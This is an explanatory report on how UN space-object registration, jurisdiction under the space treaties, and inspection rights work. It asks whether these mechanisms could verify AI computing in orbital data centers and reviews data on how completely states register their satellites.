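# Registration and Inspection Under Space Law, and Whether They Could Verify Computing Beyond Earth

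## Who answers for an object in space

Space law consists of the treaties, United Nations resolutions and national statutes that govern what states and their companies do in space. Its main treaties date from 1967 to 1979, when a few governments launched nearly all spacecraft, and they link each object in space to one or more states. Companies in the United States, China, India and Japan now plan orbital data centers, which are satellites or linked groups of satellites used mainly for computing, especially for artificial intelligence.

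Governments might one day agree to limit such computers, or at least to report them to one another, as they have done with missiles and nuclear material. They would then need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence of whether a state is keeping an agreement. Space law already provides some of what this would require. States register their satellites with the United Nations, stations on the Moon are open to visits, and governments must supervise their private operators. States also watch one another's satellites with telescopes and radars. How useful these measures could be for checking on computers depends first on which state answers for a given object.

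### Three treaties

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October. It makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space as well as for their own missions (Article VI). Every state may explore and use space, but none may claim sovereignty over any part of it, including the Moon. States may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and they may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes. The treaty contains no general ban on military satellites. Parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon (Article XII).

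The Registration Convention opened for signature in 1975. A state that launches an object must enter it in a national registry and give the UN Secretary-General a few details about it, including its "general function". The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), a small office in Vienna, keeps these reports for the Secretary-General in a public list, the UN Register.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 has fuller rules, including on inspection, for the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system. It also declares the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to setting up an international regime for exploiting them. That clause did much to deter the spacefaring powers, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

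UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty, 76 to the Registration Convention and 17 to the Moon Agreement as of 1 January 2025. The United States, Russia and China are parties to the first two, so nearly all of today's satellites come from states that have accepted a duty to register them. A state outside the Registration Convention can still report its satellites under a 1961 General Assembly resolution, which requests this information but does not require it.

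### From launch to registry

The treaties specify only that a space object includes its component parts, its launch vehicle and that vehicle's parts. An accelerator, a chip specialized for the calculations used to train and run AI models, therefore becomes part of a space object once it is installed in a satellite.

A launching State is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or facility for it, so one object can have several launching States. Under the Registration Convention, they must decide among themselves which one will register the object, and that one becomes the State of registry. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the State of registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over the object and anyone aboard while it is in space or on a celestial body. The treaty defines neither term, but lawyers usually take jurisdiction to mean the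 power to make and enforce law on board, and control to mean the power to direct what the object does.

A single launch can involve several states. KALW's *Google's Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026) reported that the Indian company TakeMe2Space, which is developing orbital data centers, sent hardware up from California in the autumn of 2026 on a rocket of the American company SpaceX. That launch involved India and the United States. If an Indian firm built a computing satellite, SpaceX launched it from California, and a Japanese company owned and operated it, the arrangement would also involve Japan.

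India is not a launching State merely because the builder is Indian, since the definition does not mention building. The United States clearly is one, because the rocket leaves from its territory. Japan's position is less certain. The convention covers a state that procures a launch, but here the buyer is a private company, and lawyers have long disputed whether a company's purchase counts as its state's. In practice, the owner's government often accepts the role of launching State and registers the satellite. If Japan and the United States agree that Japan will register it, Japan becomes the State of registry. Japanese law then applies on board, and the Japanese government can order the operator to hand over records, change the satellite's work or switch it off.

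The United States has no authority over the satellite under Article VIII, but it remains liable as a launching State. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes launching States jointly liable for damage that their object causes, and for damage on the ground they are liable without proof of fault. If the satellite falls on a house in Peru, Peru can claim against the United States as well as Japan. The Japanese company remains the owner because Article VIII does not affect ownership. If the company rents the satellite's processors to a customer in Brazil, neither the registry nor the list of launching States changes.

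Japan is the important state for verification here. No other government may take command of the satellite or demand its records from orbit just because it built or launched the satellite or has grown suspicious of it. A government that wanted to know what the accelerators were doing would have to ask Japan. If neither launching State had registered the satellite, no state could rely on Article VIII for jurisdiction over it, though both launching States would still be liable for any damage it caused.

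### Declaring, observing, gaining access, discussing

Checking an agreement about space objects can involve four steps: a state declares its objects, others observe them, others gain access to them, and the parties discuss their doubts. Existing space law covers these steps unevenly.

The UN Register is the closest thing to a declaration system. UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) lists that year's notices from Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States, among others, and one from Croatia under the 1961 resolution. Anyone can read the notices, but a reader cannot tell from a notice alone whether it is accurate or complete.

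Observation provides evidence that the declaring state does not control. Governments use their own satellites, radars and telescopes, known as national technical means, to monitor another state's conduct without entering its territory or facilities. Governments and private firms also use tracking data to build catalogs of objects in space, which do not depend on states' declarations. If an object appears in a catalog but not in the UN Register, the obvious question is why it is not registered. But a telescope on the ground can show only the outside of a satellite, not the calculations it performs.

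Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks nuclear material, can enter a declared plant, count what is there and take samples. The closest equivalent in space law is Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, which covers only stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies. No treaty gives one state a right to board another's satellite in orbit.

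Evidence about a satellite's purpose is often ambiguous. Large solar panels could power a data center or a powerful radar, and asking early may settle the question before anyone makes an accusation. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty allows a state to request consultations about another state's planned activity if that activity could harmfully interfere with peaceful uses of space. Doubt about whether a satellite matches its declaration does not obviously qualify.

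Declaration and access both require the consent of the state under scrutiny, but observation does not. Declared computing (capacity that a state has reported as such to other states) is therefore a different problem from undeclared computing. A state that has reported an orbital data center may allow closer inspection, but a state that is hiding one will refuse, and other governments will have only what they can observe from outside.

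### What is in orbit, and what companies have asked to launch

Computing in orbit exists, but only on a very small scale. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the American startup Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, an accelerator common in ground data centers, into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small AI model there. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite carrying four of its own accelerators, which together have about the computing power of one data-center server. They can run for roughly 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it away. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts the output of the satellite's solar arrays at around one kilowatt and notes that Google does not call the project a data center. Google and its partner, the satellite company Planet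 Labs, intend to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them.

China has launched more satellites for computing in orbit than anyone else. newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026), which compares launches with plans, lists 12 satellites launched by the Chinese company ADA Space by the end of July 2026. They belong to the Three-Body Computing Constellation, for which ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab plan 2,800 satellites. NSDPI's *Evaluating space based data center architectures* (2026), from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, describes the constellation as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy. This is an American interpretation of Chinese intentions, but it suggests how Washington may regard such satellites.

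Companies have applied to launch very large numbers of satellites in filings with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that American satellite operators use. A 2026 briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, lists four applications for orbital data centers that the FCC had accepted, for up to 1,000,000 satellites and for about 88,000, 51,600 and 100,000. SpaceX filed the largest, for a constellation it has since named Starmind. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), written for the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, attributes the application for 88,000 to Starcloud and the one for 51,600 to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. The application for 100,000 matches the size of the plans that newspace.im lists for the startup Orbital. Shi and Christensen also record a fifth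 application, from Cowboy Space, for 20,000 satellites.

| Company | Country | Planned satellites | Launched by 31 July 2026 | FCC approval by 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | United States | up to 1,000,000 | 0 | yes, with conditions |
| Orbital | United States | 100,000 | 0 | no |
| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 | 1 | no |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | United States | 51,600 | 0 | no |
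| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | United States | 20,000 | 0 | no |
| ADA Space (Three-Body) | China | 2,800 | 12 | not needed |

The FCC approved SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reported that it was the only one approved by that day, and that SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. According to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, the approval covers only backup radio links and the signals for tracking and commanding the satellites, which will mostly communicate by laser, and SpaceX must file more documents before it uses some of the orbits above 600 kilometers. Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to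 refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The objections included the risk of collisions and of satellites that fail before anyone can dispose of them.

The figure of a million satellites is an upper limit, not a forecast. Shi and Christensen point out that SpaceX told investors, in its stock-market listing documents, that the technology was unproven and might never be profitable. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that the same documents gave 2028 as the earliest start of deployment. More recently, Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, expects the first satellite in 2027 and describes the hardware that Nvidia has designed for it with SpaceX, a rack of 72 accelerators, compared with four on Google's test satellite. Musk is aiming for 30 launches a day by 2030,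 while SpaceX's record is 165 orbital launches in a year. Google thinks that computing in orbit could become feasible around 2035 if the price of a launch falls to about $200 a kilogram, from $1,500 or more now.

Still, even a small part of these plans would increase the number of satellites to track. SpaceX must launch a tenth of Starmind by 2035, which would be 100,000 satellites, nearly six times the roughly 17,000 that TechRadar counts as working in orbit today. The United States would probably be the State of registry for all 100,000, since an American company would own them and launch them from American soil.

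### Old categories, new machines

When states negotiated the space treaties, they were worried about nuclear weapons in orbit, claims to the Moon and debris falling on foreign soil, not computing. They wrote the rules for individual launched objects. Google's long-term design has 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of one kilometer, linked by lasers so that they work almost as one computer. Under the Registration Convention, these would be 81 separate space objects, and a state would not have to report that they work together.

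Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London argues that orbital data centers strain three legal ideas: a state's responsibility for its national activities, the launching State's liability for damage, and the jurisdiction of the State of registry. All three assume public missions and physical effects, whereas a data center in orbit sells a service to people in countries that had no part in the launch. Ali fears "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which operators pick a State of registry for its lenient law, and he proposes that states register only objects with which they have a genuine link. The term "genuine link" comes from the law of the sea, where shipowners have long flown the flags of convenient countries.

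He is mainly concerned with who governs the world's data, and the gap there may be smaller than it looks. The Mondaq briefing notes that the European Union's data-protection law binds a company wherever it processes data, and that American law reaches data a provider holds, even on servers outside the United States. Many rules would therefore apply to an operator's computing in orbit without relying on Article VIII. Arbitrage would do more harm to an agreement on computing, which would bind only the states that signed it. A satellite operator has less choice of registry than a shipowner, since only a launching State may register a satellite. But a company could set up a subsidiary in a state outside the agreement, buy its launch through that subsidiary, and ask that state to register the satellite.

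No publicly known international agreement limits how much computing a state may put in space or what it may compute there, and none seems close. The European Union is drafting a Space Act, but according to the International Bar Association's *In orbit*, it will probably not regulate data centers in space specifically. A state could launch a thousand computing satellites and register each with a vague but truthful line about its function without breaking any of the three treaties.

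## What a state must tell the United Nations about a space object

The UN Register began as a voluntary list. In December 1961, the General Assembly adopted resolution 1721 B, which called on states that launch objects into orbit or beyond "to furnish information promptly" to its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, through the Secretary-General. The resolution, quoted in *Some Considerations on How to Improve the UN Register* (2023), does not list required details, so each government chooses what to send. The United Nations has kept the Register since 1962, according to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*.

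States outside the Registration Convention still report under the resolution. For *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), UNOOSA questioned officials from 46 states and the European Space Agency about how they register satellites. Kenya, Malaysia, Monaco, the Philippines and Thailand had made their latest reports this way. UNOOSA publishes these reports and those of treaty parties in separate series of documents. In *The United Nations Registry of Space Objects*, the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell combined the two series and found that the information varies by document but usually includes a designation, a launch date and something about the orbit.

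### Choosing the State of registry

The Registration Convention entered into force in September 1976. Article II covers the entry in a national registry, and Article IV covers the report to the Secretary-General.

Under Article II of the United Nations' *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space*, each state decides what its national registry contains. One government in UNOOSA's study keeps its space registry as an annex to its register of aircraft. A government could record how many accelerators each satellite carries without any change to the treaty, but the treaty does not require this.

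The convention gives launching States no test for deciding which of them will register an object. Many officials told UNOOSA that their state registers a satellite if the state or a company under its jurisdiction effectively controls it. They also consider who owns and paid for the satellite, who licensed it, and which government can supervise the operator. States with launch sites sometimes reluctantly register a foreign satellite so that it is not left without a State of registry. Because of the liability involved, many governments and some launch companies want to settle the State of registry before they agree to a launch.

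The American filing for January 2025, in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025), includes 37 objects from a shared launch from California on 14 January. The last of them has the designator 2025-009DJ, which belongs to the 105th object in the launch's sequence, so at least 68 others are missing from the American list. Many of these were foreign satellites, which the United States leaves to other governments to register. Britain, for example, registered ForgeStar-1A, a satellite launched from California in June 2025. The entry published by the United Nations (2025) lists the United Kingdom as State of registry and Vandenberg Space Force Base in the United States as the launch site.

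Governments also disagree about who counts as a launching State. The UK government's *UK Supplementary Registry of Space Objects* (2020) treats as a launching State any state that procured the launch "or whose nationals did". On that reading, a company that buys a launch makes its home state a launching State. Some Spanish-speaking officials told UNOOSA that the Spanish version of the treaty uses *promueva*, "promotes", where the English has "procures". The Spanish word could cover a government that only encouraged a launch.

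The United States notes in its filings that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for every object it registers, and that it registers them to make the treaties more effective in practice. Another state in UNOOSA's study accepts responsibility for some of its companies' satellites but does not register them, because it does not consider itself a launching State. If a company operating from that country bought a launch abroad for a computing satellite, the government might therefore supervise the company without listing the satellite in its registry.

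### The required details

Article IV requires the State of registry to give the Secretary-General five items about each object:

- the name of the launching State or States;
- a designator or registration number;
- the date of launch, and the territory or location from which it took place;
- the basic orbital parameters, including four figures: nodal period, inclination, apogee and perigee;
- the general function of the object.

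The designator usually follows an international numbering scheme. In 2025-009DJ, the first number is the year, the second is the launch's place in that year's sequence, and the letters identify one object from the launch. The nodal period is the time between successive northward crossings of the equator. Inclination is the angle between the orbit and the equator, while apogee and perigee are the orbit's highest and lowest altitudes. These figures show roughly which band of space the satellite occupies, but predicting where it will be at a given moment requires further figures and frequent updates.

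The general function is the only item about the satellite's purpose, and the treaty sets no minimum level of detail for it. The United States uses five letter codes. A is for spacecraft that test spaceflight techniques and technology, and B is for those that explore the upper atmosphere or outer space. C covers "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications". D is for spent rocket stages and other objects that no longer work, and E is for reusable transport systems.

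In its filing for January 2025, the United States gave the letter C to every working spacecraft it listed as newly launched. These included SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, Planet Labs imaging satellites, the Moon lander Blue Ghost, and Blue Ring Pathfinder, a Blue Origin technology test. They also included 24 satellites named USA 463 to USA 486, a series the American government uses for its military and intelligence satellites. The only other newly launched objects on the list were three used rocket stages, coded D. The code is accurate in every case, but a reader who had only the code could not tell an internet satellite from a spy satellite or identify one that ran AI models.

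The duty to register applies to objects launched "into Earth orbit or beyond", so it includes lunar landers such as Blue Ghost. But the five required items include figures for an orbit and no position on the surface. A state could meet the treaty's requirements for a computing station on the Moon without giving its location there. The American filing has a heading for objects deployed on another celestial body, with "None" beneath it because Blue Ghost was still circling the Earth at the end of January.

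### Later changes

Under Article IV, a State of registry "may" send further information about an object from time to time, but it has no general duty to report a change of owner, orbit or use. If an operator switched a satellite from processing weather images to training AI models for an army, the State could leave the original entry unchanged.

After registering an object, a state must also report when the object is no longer in Earth orbit, though only to the greatest extent feasible and as soon as practicable. The American filing for January 2025 has more than 100 such notices, each with only a designator and a date. Some concern pieces from a launch in 1975. The filing also corrects two names in earlier reports, including that of a weather satellite, changed from GOES-U to GOES 19.

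A notice of this kind would matter to an agreement on computing because it would reduce the total capacity that a state had declared. It would be fairly easy to check, since other governments can track an object until it re-enters the atmosphere. A satellite that has stopped working but remains in orbit would be harder to account for, because the treaty does not require a state to report the failure, and the entry for a failed data center would look the same as that of a working one.

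### From launch to publication

For American launches, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration of space objects* requires the launch company to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the details of each object within 30 days, except for objects that the US government owns and registers itself. The government then compiles a list, and its mission in Vienna sends it to the Secretary-General with a diplomatic note. UNOOSA enters the objects in the Register and publishes the list as a UN document.

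The convention's only deadline is "as soon as practicable". According to UNOOSA's study, governments interpret this as anything from days to years, depending on their procedures and how many satellites they launch. The United States sent its list for January 2025 on 25 April, and UNOOSA entered the objects in the Register on 10 June. The United States sent its combined list for May and June 2025 on 29 September. UNOOSA entered those objects on 3 October, and the United Nations document listing them is dated 23 December. Satellites launched on 2 May were therefore registered five months after launch and published nearly eight months after it. Britain's ForgeStar-1A, a single satellite, was in the Register within two months of launch.

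By then some of the information is out of date. The American table gives each satellite's orbit at the end of the month it covers, and new satellites often take weeks or months to climb to their working altitude. On 31 May 2025, most of the Starlink satellites launched on 2 May were above 475 kilometers, but two were still near 410.

The United States did not report the satellite CY-SAT-1 to the United Nations until after it had left orbit. The January 2025 filing gives its launch date as 8 April 2024, and it came down on 14 January 2025. The treaty does not clearly forbid such a delay, since a government can argue that an earlier report was not practicable. The delay does little harm for a small student or research satellite. But an agreement on orbital computing would need a fixed deadline, because a state could otherwise complete a large training run before it had to report the satellites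 that performed it.

### What UNOOSA can do with a filing

Article III requires the Secretary-General to record the information that states send and to give "full and open access" to it, but grants no power to verify it. UNOOSA cannot demand an operator's documents, inspect a satellite before launch or penalize a state for a false entry. Each American filing has a footnote stating that the United Nations reproduces the data as received.

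The office can still encourage states to report more. In 2023 it said that its contacts with governments during the study had prompted them to register some older objects. Since 2001 it has also run an online index that lets states see which objects remain unregistered. UNOOSA says states have registered about 85 percent of satellites and other spacecraft, a figure that the next section examines. The index can help a reader find an unregistered satellite, but not one that a state has registered under a misleading function. In February 2026 the index was offline because of changes to UNOOSA's website, so readers had to search the filings themselves.

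The volume of filings is another difficulty. The office received over 2,050 satellite registrations in 2022. The American document for May and June 2025 runs to 34 pages and lists about 29 objects a page. At that rate, the first 100,000 satellites of SpaceX's planned Starmind constellation would fill about 3,400 pages. Some officials in UNOOSA's study asked whether states should register large constellations by batch instead of satellite by satellite, and governments have asked the office to look for more efficient ways to process such registrations. Batch registration would save work, but a single description could hide differences in hardware between satellites in the same batch.

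### Voluntary additions

In 2007 the General Assembly adopted resolution 62/101, which recommends more uniform and detailed registration. It asks states to use the international designator, Coordinated Universal Time and standard units. A presentation on the website of the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, summarizes several other requests. States should report the position of a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator. They should also report a change in a satellite's operating status, its move to a disposal orbit and the date it re-enters the atmosphere. In a joint launch they should register each object separately, and launch companies should advise satellite owners to contact the appropriate government about registration.

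Two other recommendations are more relevant to computing. The General Assembly asked for any useful information about an object's function beyond the general function in the treaty. It also suggested that, when supervision of a satellite changes in orbit, the State of registry report the date, the new owner or operator, and any change of function. A government that followed both could tell the United Nations that a satellite ran AI models, and later that a different company had taken it over. Neither recommendation is binding.

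UNOOSA turned the resolution into a model registration form. It covers the treaty's items and voluntary ones, such as the satellite's owner or operator, a website and changes in the satellite's status. Many governments in the 2023 study based their national forms on it, and a few translated it. The form has no field for electrical power, computing hardware or customers, although a state could add such information in its own words.

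The newest guidance is the *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which UNOOSA presented in September 2025. It groups its advice under four headings: establish, maintain, report and evolve. It advises governments to give their registry a basis in law, open it to the public, put one authority in charge, keep a contact for each operator, and update entries when satellites change hands or re-enter. It also advises them to agree on the State of registry before launch and to send UNOOSA voluntary details as well as the required ones. The "evolve" part concerns newer activities. In its presentation, UNOOSA mentioned large constellations, debris removal, resource extraction and transfers of ownership in orbit, but not orbital data centers. UNOOSA describes the toolkit as a practical guide to what states already do, and it adds no obligations.

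### A worked example: Starcloud-1

Starcloud-1, an American test satellite with an Nvidia H100 accelerator, launched in November 2025. UNOOSA's February 2026 lists did not yet include it, because the latest American filing they listed covered May and June 2025. The United States may have filed for it since.

China's Three-Body computing satellites, launched in May 2025, are no easier to find. UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2025), a list from August of that year, includes only one Chinese filing. Its document number is well below that of the American filing of April 2025, so it probably predates the launch. The same filing was the only Chinese one on UNOOSA's list for 2026, which still marked it as awaiting processing.

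The entry below is therefore hypothetical, showing what the United States would report about Starcloud-1 if it used the same table as in 2025. The designator, launch site and orbit come from the tracking page *Spacecraft information*. The launch date comes from *STARCLOUD-1*, a page in the database of SatNOGS, a volunteer network of ground stations. The orbital figures date from February 2026, but a real filing would probably give figures for the end of November 2025.

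| Field in the American table | Hypothetical entry | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| International designator | 2025-248L | the eleventh object in the sequence for that year's launch 248 |
| Name | Starcloud-1 | the operator's name, by inference |
| Date of launch | 2 November 2025 | when it reached space |
| Location of launch | AFETR | it left from the Eastern Test Range in Florida |
| Nodal period | about 94.7 minutes | it circles the Earth about 15 times a day |
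| Inclination | 45.4 degrees | how far north and south it travels |
| Apogee | 516 km | it is in low orbit |
| Perigee | 510 km | its orbit is nearly circular |
| General function | C | it has some practical use |
| Date of decay | blank | the United States has not reported its re-entry |

The table has no column for the launching State, the first item that Article IV requires. A reader can tell that the United States is one here because the satellite launched from Florida. The name Starcloud-1 is useful only because the company named the satellite after itself. SatNOGS lists another name, Lumen-1, which would have revealed less. The code C is a guess based on American practice. Code A, for testing technology, would arguably suit the satellite better but would reveal no more about computing.

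The entry omits almost everything needed to estimate computing capacity. SatNOGS gives the satellite's mass as 60 kilograms and identifies its accelerator, but the American table has no place for either. It also has no place for the number of accelerators or the electrical power available to run them. Power is especially useful to know because it limits how many chips can work at once and for how long. The entry also leaves out the customers, the software and any links to other satellites.

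A satellite's orbit is only a weak clue to its purpose. A data center operator might want an orbit that stays in sunlight most of the time, as some near-polar orbits do. But imaging and radar satellites also use near-polar orbits, including the Planet Labs satellites in the January 2025 filing, which have inclinations of about 97 degrees. Starcloud-1 has an inclination of 45 degrees, which is far from polar, although it carries an accelerator.

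If the United States filled in every part of the model form, the entry for Starcloud-1 could also name Starcloud as the operator, link to its website and describe the satellite's function more fully. SatNOGS describes the function as testing AI processing in orbit, with uses such as spotting wildfires and tracking weather. The entry could truthfully summarize this as "processing of Earth observation data", but the same phrase would fit many ordinary imaging satellites. Under current practice, a satellite carrying Starmind's rack of 72 accelerators would get the same letter C as Starcloud-1, which carries one chip.

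## How completely and honestly states have registered their satellites

States have done best at registering their satellites at all, less well at registering them soon after launch, and worst at writing entries that give a true idea of the satellite.

### Comparing the Register with tracking data

Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, made their own list of satellites and compared it with states' filings to measure how complete the filings were. They started from the US military's object catalog and added published information and astronomical observations. They counted only payloads (working spacecraft), not spent rocket stages or debris.

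Their list had 7,113 payloads launched between October 1957 and December 2014. By July 2017 states had registered 6,728 of them, or 94.6 percent.

The share falls if the list includes more recent launches. Of 7,413 payloads launched up to April 2016, states had registered 91 percent by that month and 92 percent by July 2017. But in July 2017 the public UN documents covered only 35 percent of the 226 payloads launched in 2015, 15 percent of the 221 launched in 2016, and none of the 151 launched so far in 2017.

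Those low figures mostly reflected delay. In December 2017 UNOOSA added newer American, Russian and Chinese data to its database, leaving only 60 payloads from 2016 missing. The share for that year had risen from 15 percent to roughly 73 percent in five months. McDowell's *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* gives the new total as 7,106 of the 7,575 payloads launched through 2016, or 93.8 percent.

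The Register also has entries that should not be there. According to McDowell's *Complications*, China registered a 1974 satellite that never reached space, and the United States registered a payload called Celestis 4 that did not exist. France and Germany both registered the same two Symphonie satellites. Counting every entry would therefore slightly overstate how complete the Register is, and McDowell corrects for this.

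A comparison of this kind cannot reveal a satellite that no tracker or amateur observer noticed, so its count of satellites missing from the register is a minimum.

### Reasons for omission

Jakhu and colleagues set aside 59 unregistered payloads from 2014 as merely late, which left 326. They assigned each of these a probable reason for not being registered. The United States owned 114 of them, China 34, and Russia or the Soviet Union 27. The rows of the researchers' table add up to 323, not the 326 given in their text, and the paper does not explain the difference. A later version of the table, *Unregistered Satellites*, covers launches to the end of 2016, and its rows add up to its stated total of 469.

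| Probable reason | Launches to end of 2014 | Launches to end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The state thought the object did not need registering | 71 | 87 |
| Deliberate omission | 17 | 20 |
| Accidental omission | 71 | 140 |
| Dispute or confusion over which state should register | 51 | 76 |
| The state was not yet registering satellites, or never had | 55 | 66 |
| The state registered some satellites and not others, for no known reason | 22 | 17 |
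| The state had sent no recent filings | 36 | 63 |
| Total | 323 | 469 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the later count includes the 60 payloads from 2016, many of which were probably just late.

Eight of the 17 deliberate omissions are Soviet: six planetary probes that failed in Earth orbit and that Moscow never acknowledged, and two space weapons tests in 1966. Seven are Chinese: the military satellite Kuaizhou-1 and six satellites built in Shanghai that China left out when it registered its earlier launches. The other two are American: a rumored secret satellite from 1990 that the US catalog also omits, and a secret spacecraft that maneuvers but appears in the catalog as debris. The later table adds Kuaizhou-2 and a South African military satellite supplied by Russia, as well as a second spacecraft of that American type.

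Accidental omissions often came in groups. Eleven Soviet satellites from July and August 1970 are missing, probably because a document was lost. The United States forgot to register its launches in September 2013 and, in the later count, those in December 2013 too, a total of 21 satellites. The European Space Agency (ESA) forgot to register its launches in 2011 and 2012. The United States also failed to register Iridium 33, a communications satellite launched on a Russian rocket. When it collided with a dead Russian satellite in 2009, its ownership was clear despite the missing entry.

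The objects that states thought exempt include 32 early American satellites that re-entered before the 1961 resolution. The Soviet Union retroactively registered its own satellites from that period. Another 39 were instrument packages or small satellites that the launching State did not count as full payloads. *Complications* describes some that stayed attached to rocket stages and others that rode on satellites with their own entries. McDowell left those riding on other satellites out of his count because he could not easily distinguish them from a single satellite carrying several countries' experiments. A computer mounted on another operator's satellite would raise the same difficulty.

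The 2018 list of governments that had not registered anything included Vietnam, Singapore, Iran, Switzerland and Portugal. Portugal registered satellites for the first time in 2024, as did Armenia, Ireland and Qatar, according to UNOOSA's annual report for that year, *From Strategy to Action* (2025).

Lawyers can disagree about whether states outside the Registration Convention broke any rule by not registering satellites. Jakhu and colleagues argue that the 1961 resolution has become customary international law, which binds states when they follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. They note that 23 states had filed under the resolution by early 2017, nine of which were still outside the convention. But a state can file without believing it must, and UNOOSA calls registration under the resolution voluntary. If UNOOSA is right, Israel, which was outside the convention and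 had filed nothing since 1995, was free not to register the 15 satellites that the later table attributes to its lack of filings.

The reasons in these tables are inferred from the pattern of filings, since governments seldom explain why an entry is missing. Jakhu and colleagues put a question mark beside four American military satellites they list as errors. If all four omissions were deliberate, the total number of deliberate omissions would be 21, or about 0.3 percent of the payloads on their list. McDowell blames most omissions on oversight or on confusion about which state should register.

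### Disputes over who registers

The largest group of disputed satellites belonged to Intelsat, which governments set up to run international communications satellites. The United States, where Intelsat had its headquarters, registered Intelsat's satellites only until 1981. Jakhu and colleagues count 28 Intelsat satellites launched between 1981 and 1998 that have no entry in the register. Most no longer work, but all are still in orbit.

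An intergovernmental organization can keep its own registry once it declares that it accepts the Registration Convention. ESA has done this, but Intelsat never made the declaration. The United States appears to have held that only Intelsat could register its satellites, so nobody registered them. Jakhu and colleagues think that the United States should register at least 15 of them and agree with France on who should register the other 13, which flew on the French-run Ariane rocket. Intelsat later became a private company, and the United States registers the company's newer satellites.

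Britain took a similar position on Inmarsat, a London-based satellite communications organization that also later became a company. In 2002 it told the United Nations that it was neither the launching State nor the State of registry for Inmarsat's satellites. On that view, the only possible launching States for nine satellites from the 1990s were the states whose rockets had carried them. Jakhu and colleagues object that a British company by then owned the satellites and should count as having procured them.

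The Netherlands denied that it had to register NSS-6 and NSS-7, two satellites launched in 2002 for the Dutch company New Skies, because the company's contract provided for delivery in orbit. It did accept responsibility for their operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Years later it added them to its national registry, noting that they were not registered with the United Nations. Jakhu and colleagues argue that New Skies had arranged the launches and presented the satellites as its own at the time, which would make the Netherlands a launching State whatever the contract said.

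Other satellites went unregistered when their owners belonged to corporate groups spanning more than one country. A British subsidiary of the operator SES owned SES-3 when it launched in 2011, and an American subsidiary later took it over. Neither Britain nor the United States registered it. ProtoStar 1 launched on a French rocket for the American subsidiary of a Bermuda company, and none of the three governments registered it. Satellites in public programs also went unregistered. *Unregistered Satellites* lists 14 satellites of Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, that neither the Union nor ESA, its technical agent, had registered by December 2017.

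A computing satellite that its manufacturer sold to a foreign company after launch could go unregistered in the same way. Jakhu and colleagues suggest giving the main responsibility for registration to the launch provider's state. One advantage is that every satellite needs a rocket and relatively few states launch them. McDowell already takes this approach to the disputed satellites in *Complications*. He counts those that flew on Ariane as unregistered French satellites, reasoning that France could have made sure another state registered them.

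But registration also brings jurisdiction, so the United States would gain legal control of every foreign satellite that an American rocket carried, unless the owner's government agreed to register it instead. It can also be unclear which state launched a satellite. In 2004 Sea Launch, a venture with American and Russian participants, launched the American satellite Telstar 18 from a floating platform. Neither government recorded the launch, and the satellite went unregistered.

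### Delay and large constellations

Jakhu and colleagues found that states usually registered a satellite within one to two years of launch. States took ten years or more to register about 140 satellites, many of them registered since about 2003, when the United Nations and several governments tried to clear old cases. In July 2014 Luxembourg reported 16 satellites, some launched as early as 1988. Jakhu and colleagues argue that "as soon as practicable" should now mean hours or days.

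Some of the delay occurs at the United Nations. Russia sent its data for April 2014 in July of that year, and the UN published them in November. In July 2025, UNOOSA listed 20 submissions as being processed. Five of these, from Pakistan, Germany, Japan, China and Italy, were still among the 24 on its list dated 23 February 2026.

Delays of this length barely affected the share of satellites registered when companies launched a couple of hundred a year, but they now affect it a good deal. In November 2023 UNOOSA reported that states had registered 15,550 of almost 17,000 satellites, about 92 percent. At the end of 2024 the figure was 18,123 of 20,339, or 89 percent. UNOOSA put the share at about 88 percent in July 2025 and about 85 percent in February 2026.

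Registrations rose from over 2,050 in 2022 to 2,434 in 2024. UNOOSA announced with its annual report for 2025 that states had registered 2,636 satellites that year, a record. UNOOSA (2026) gives the same number.

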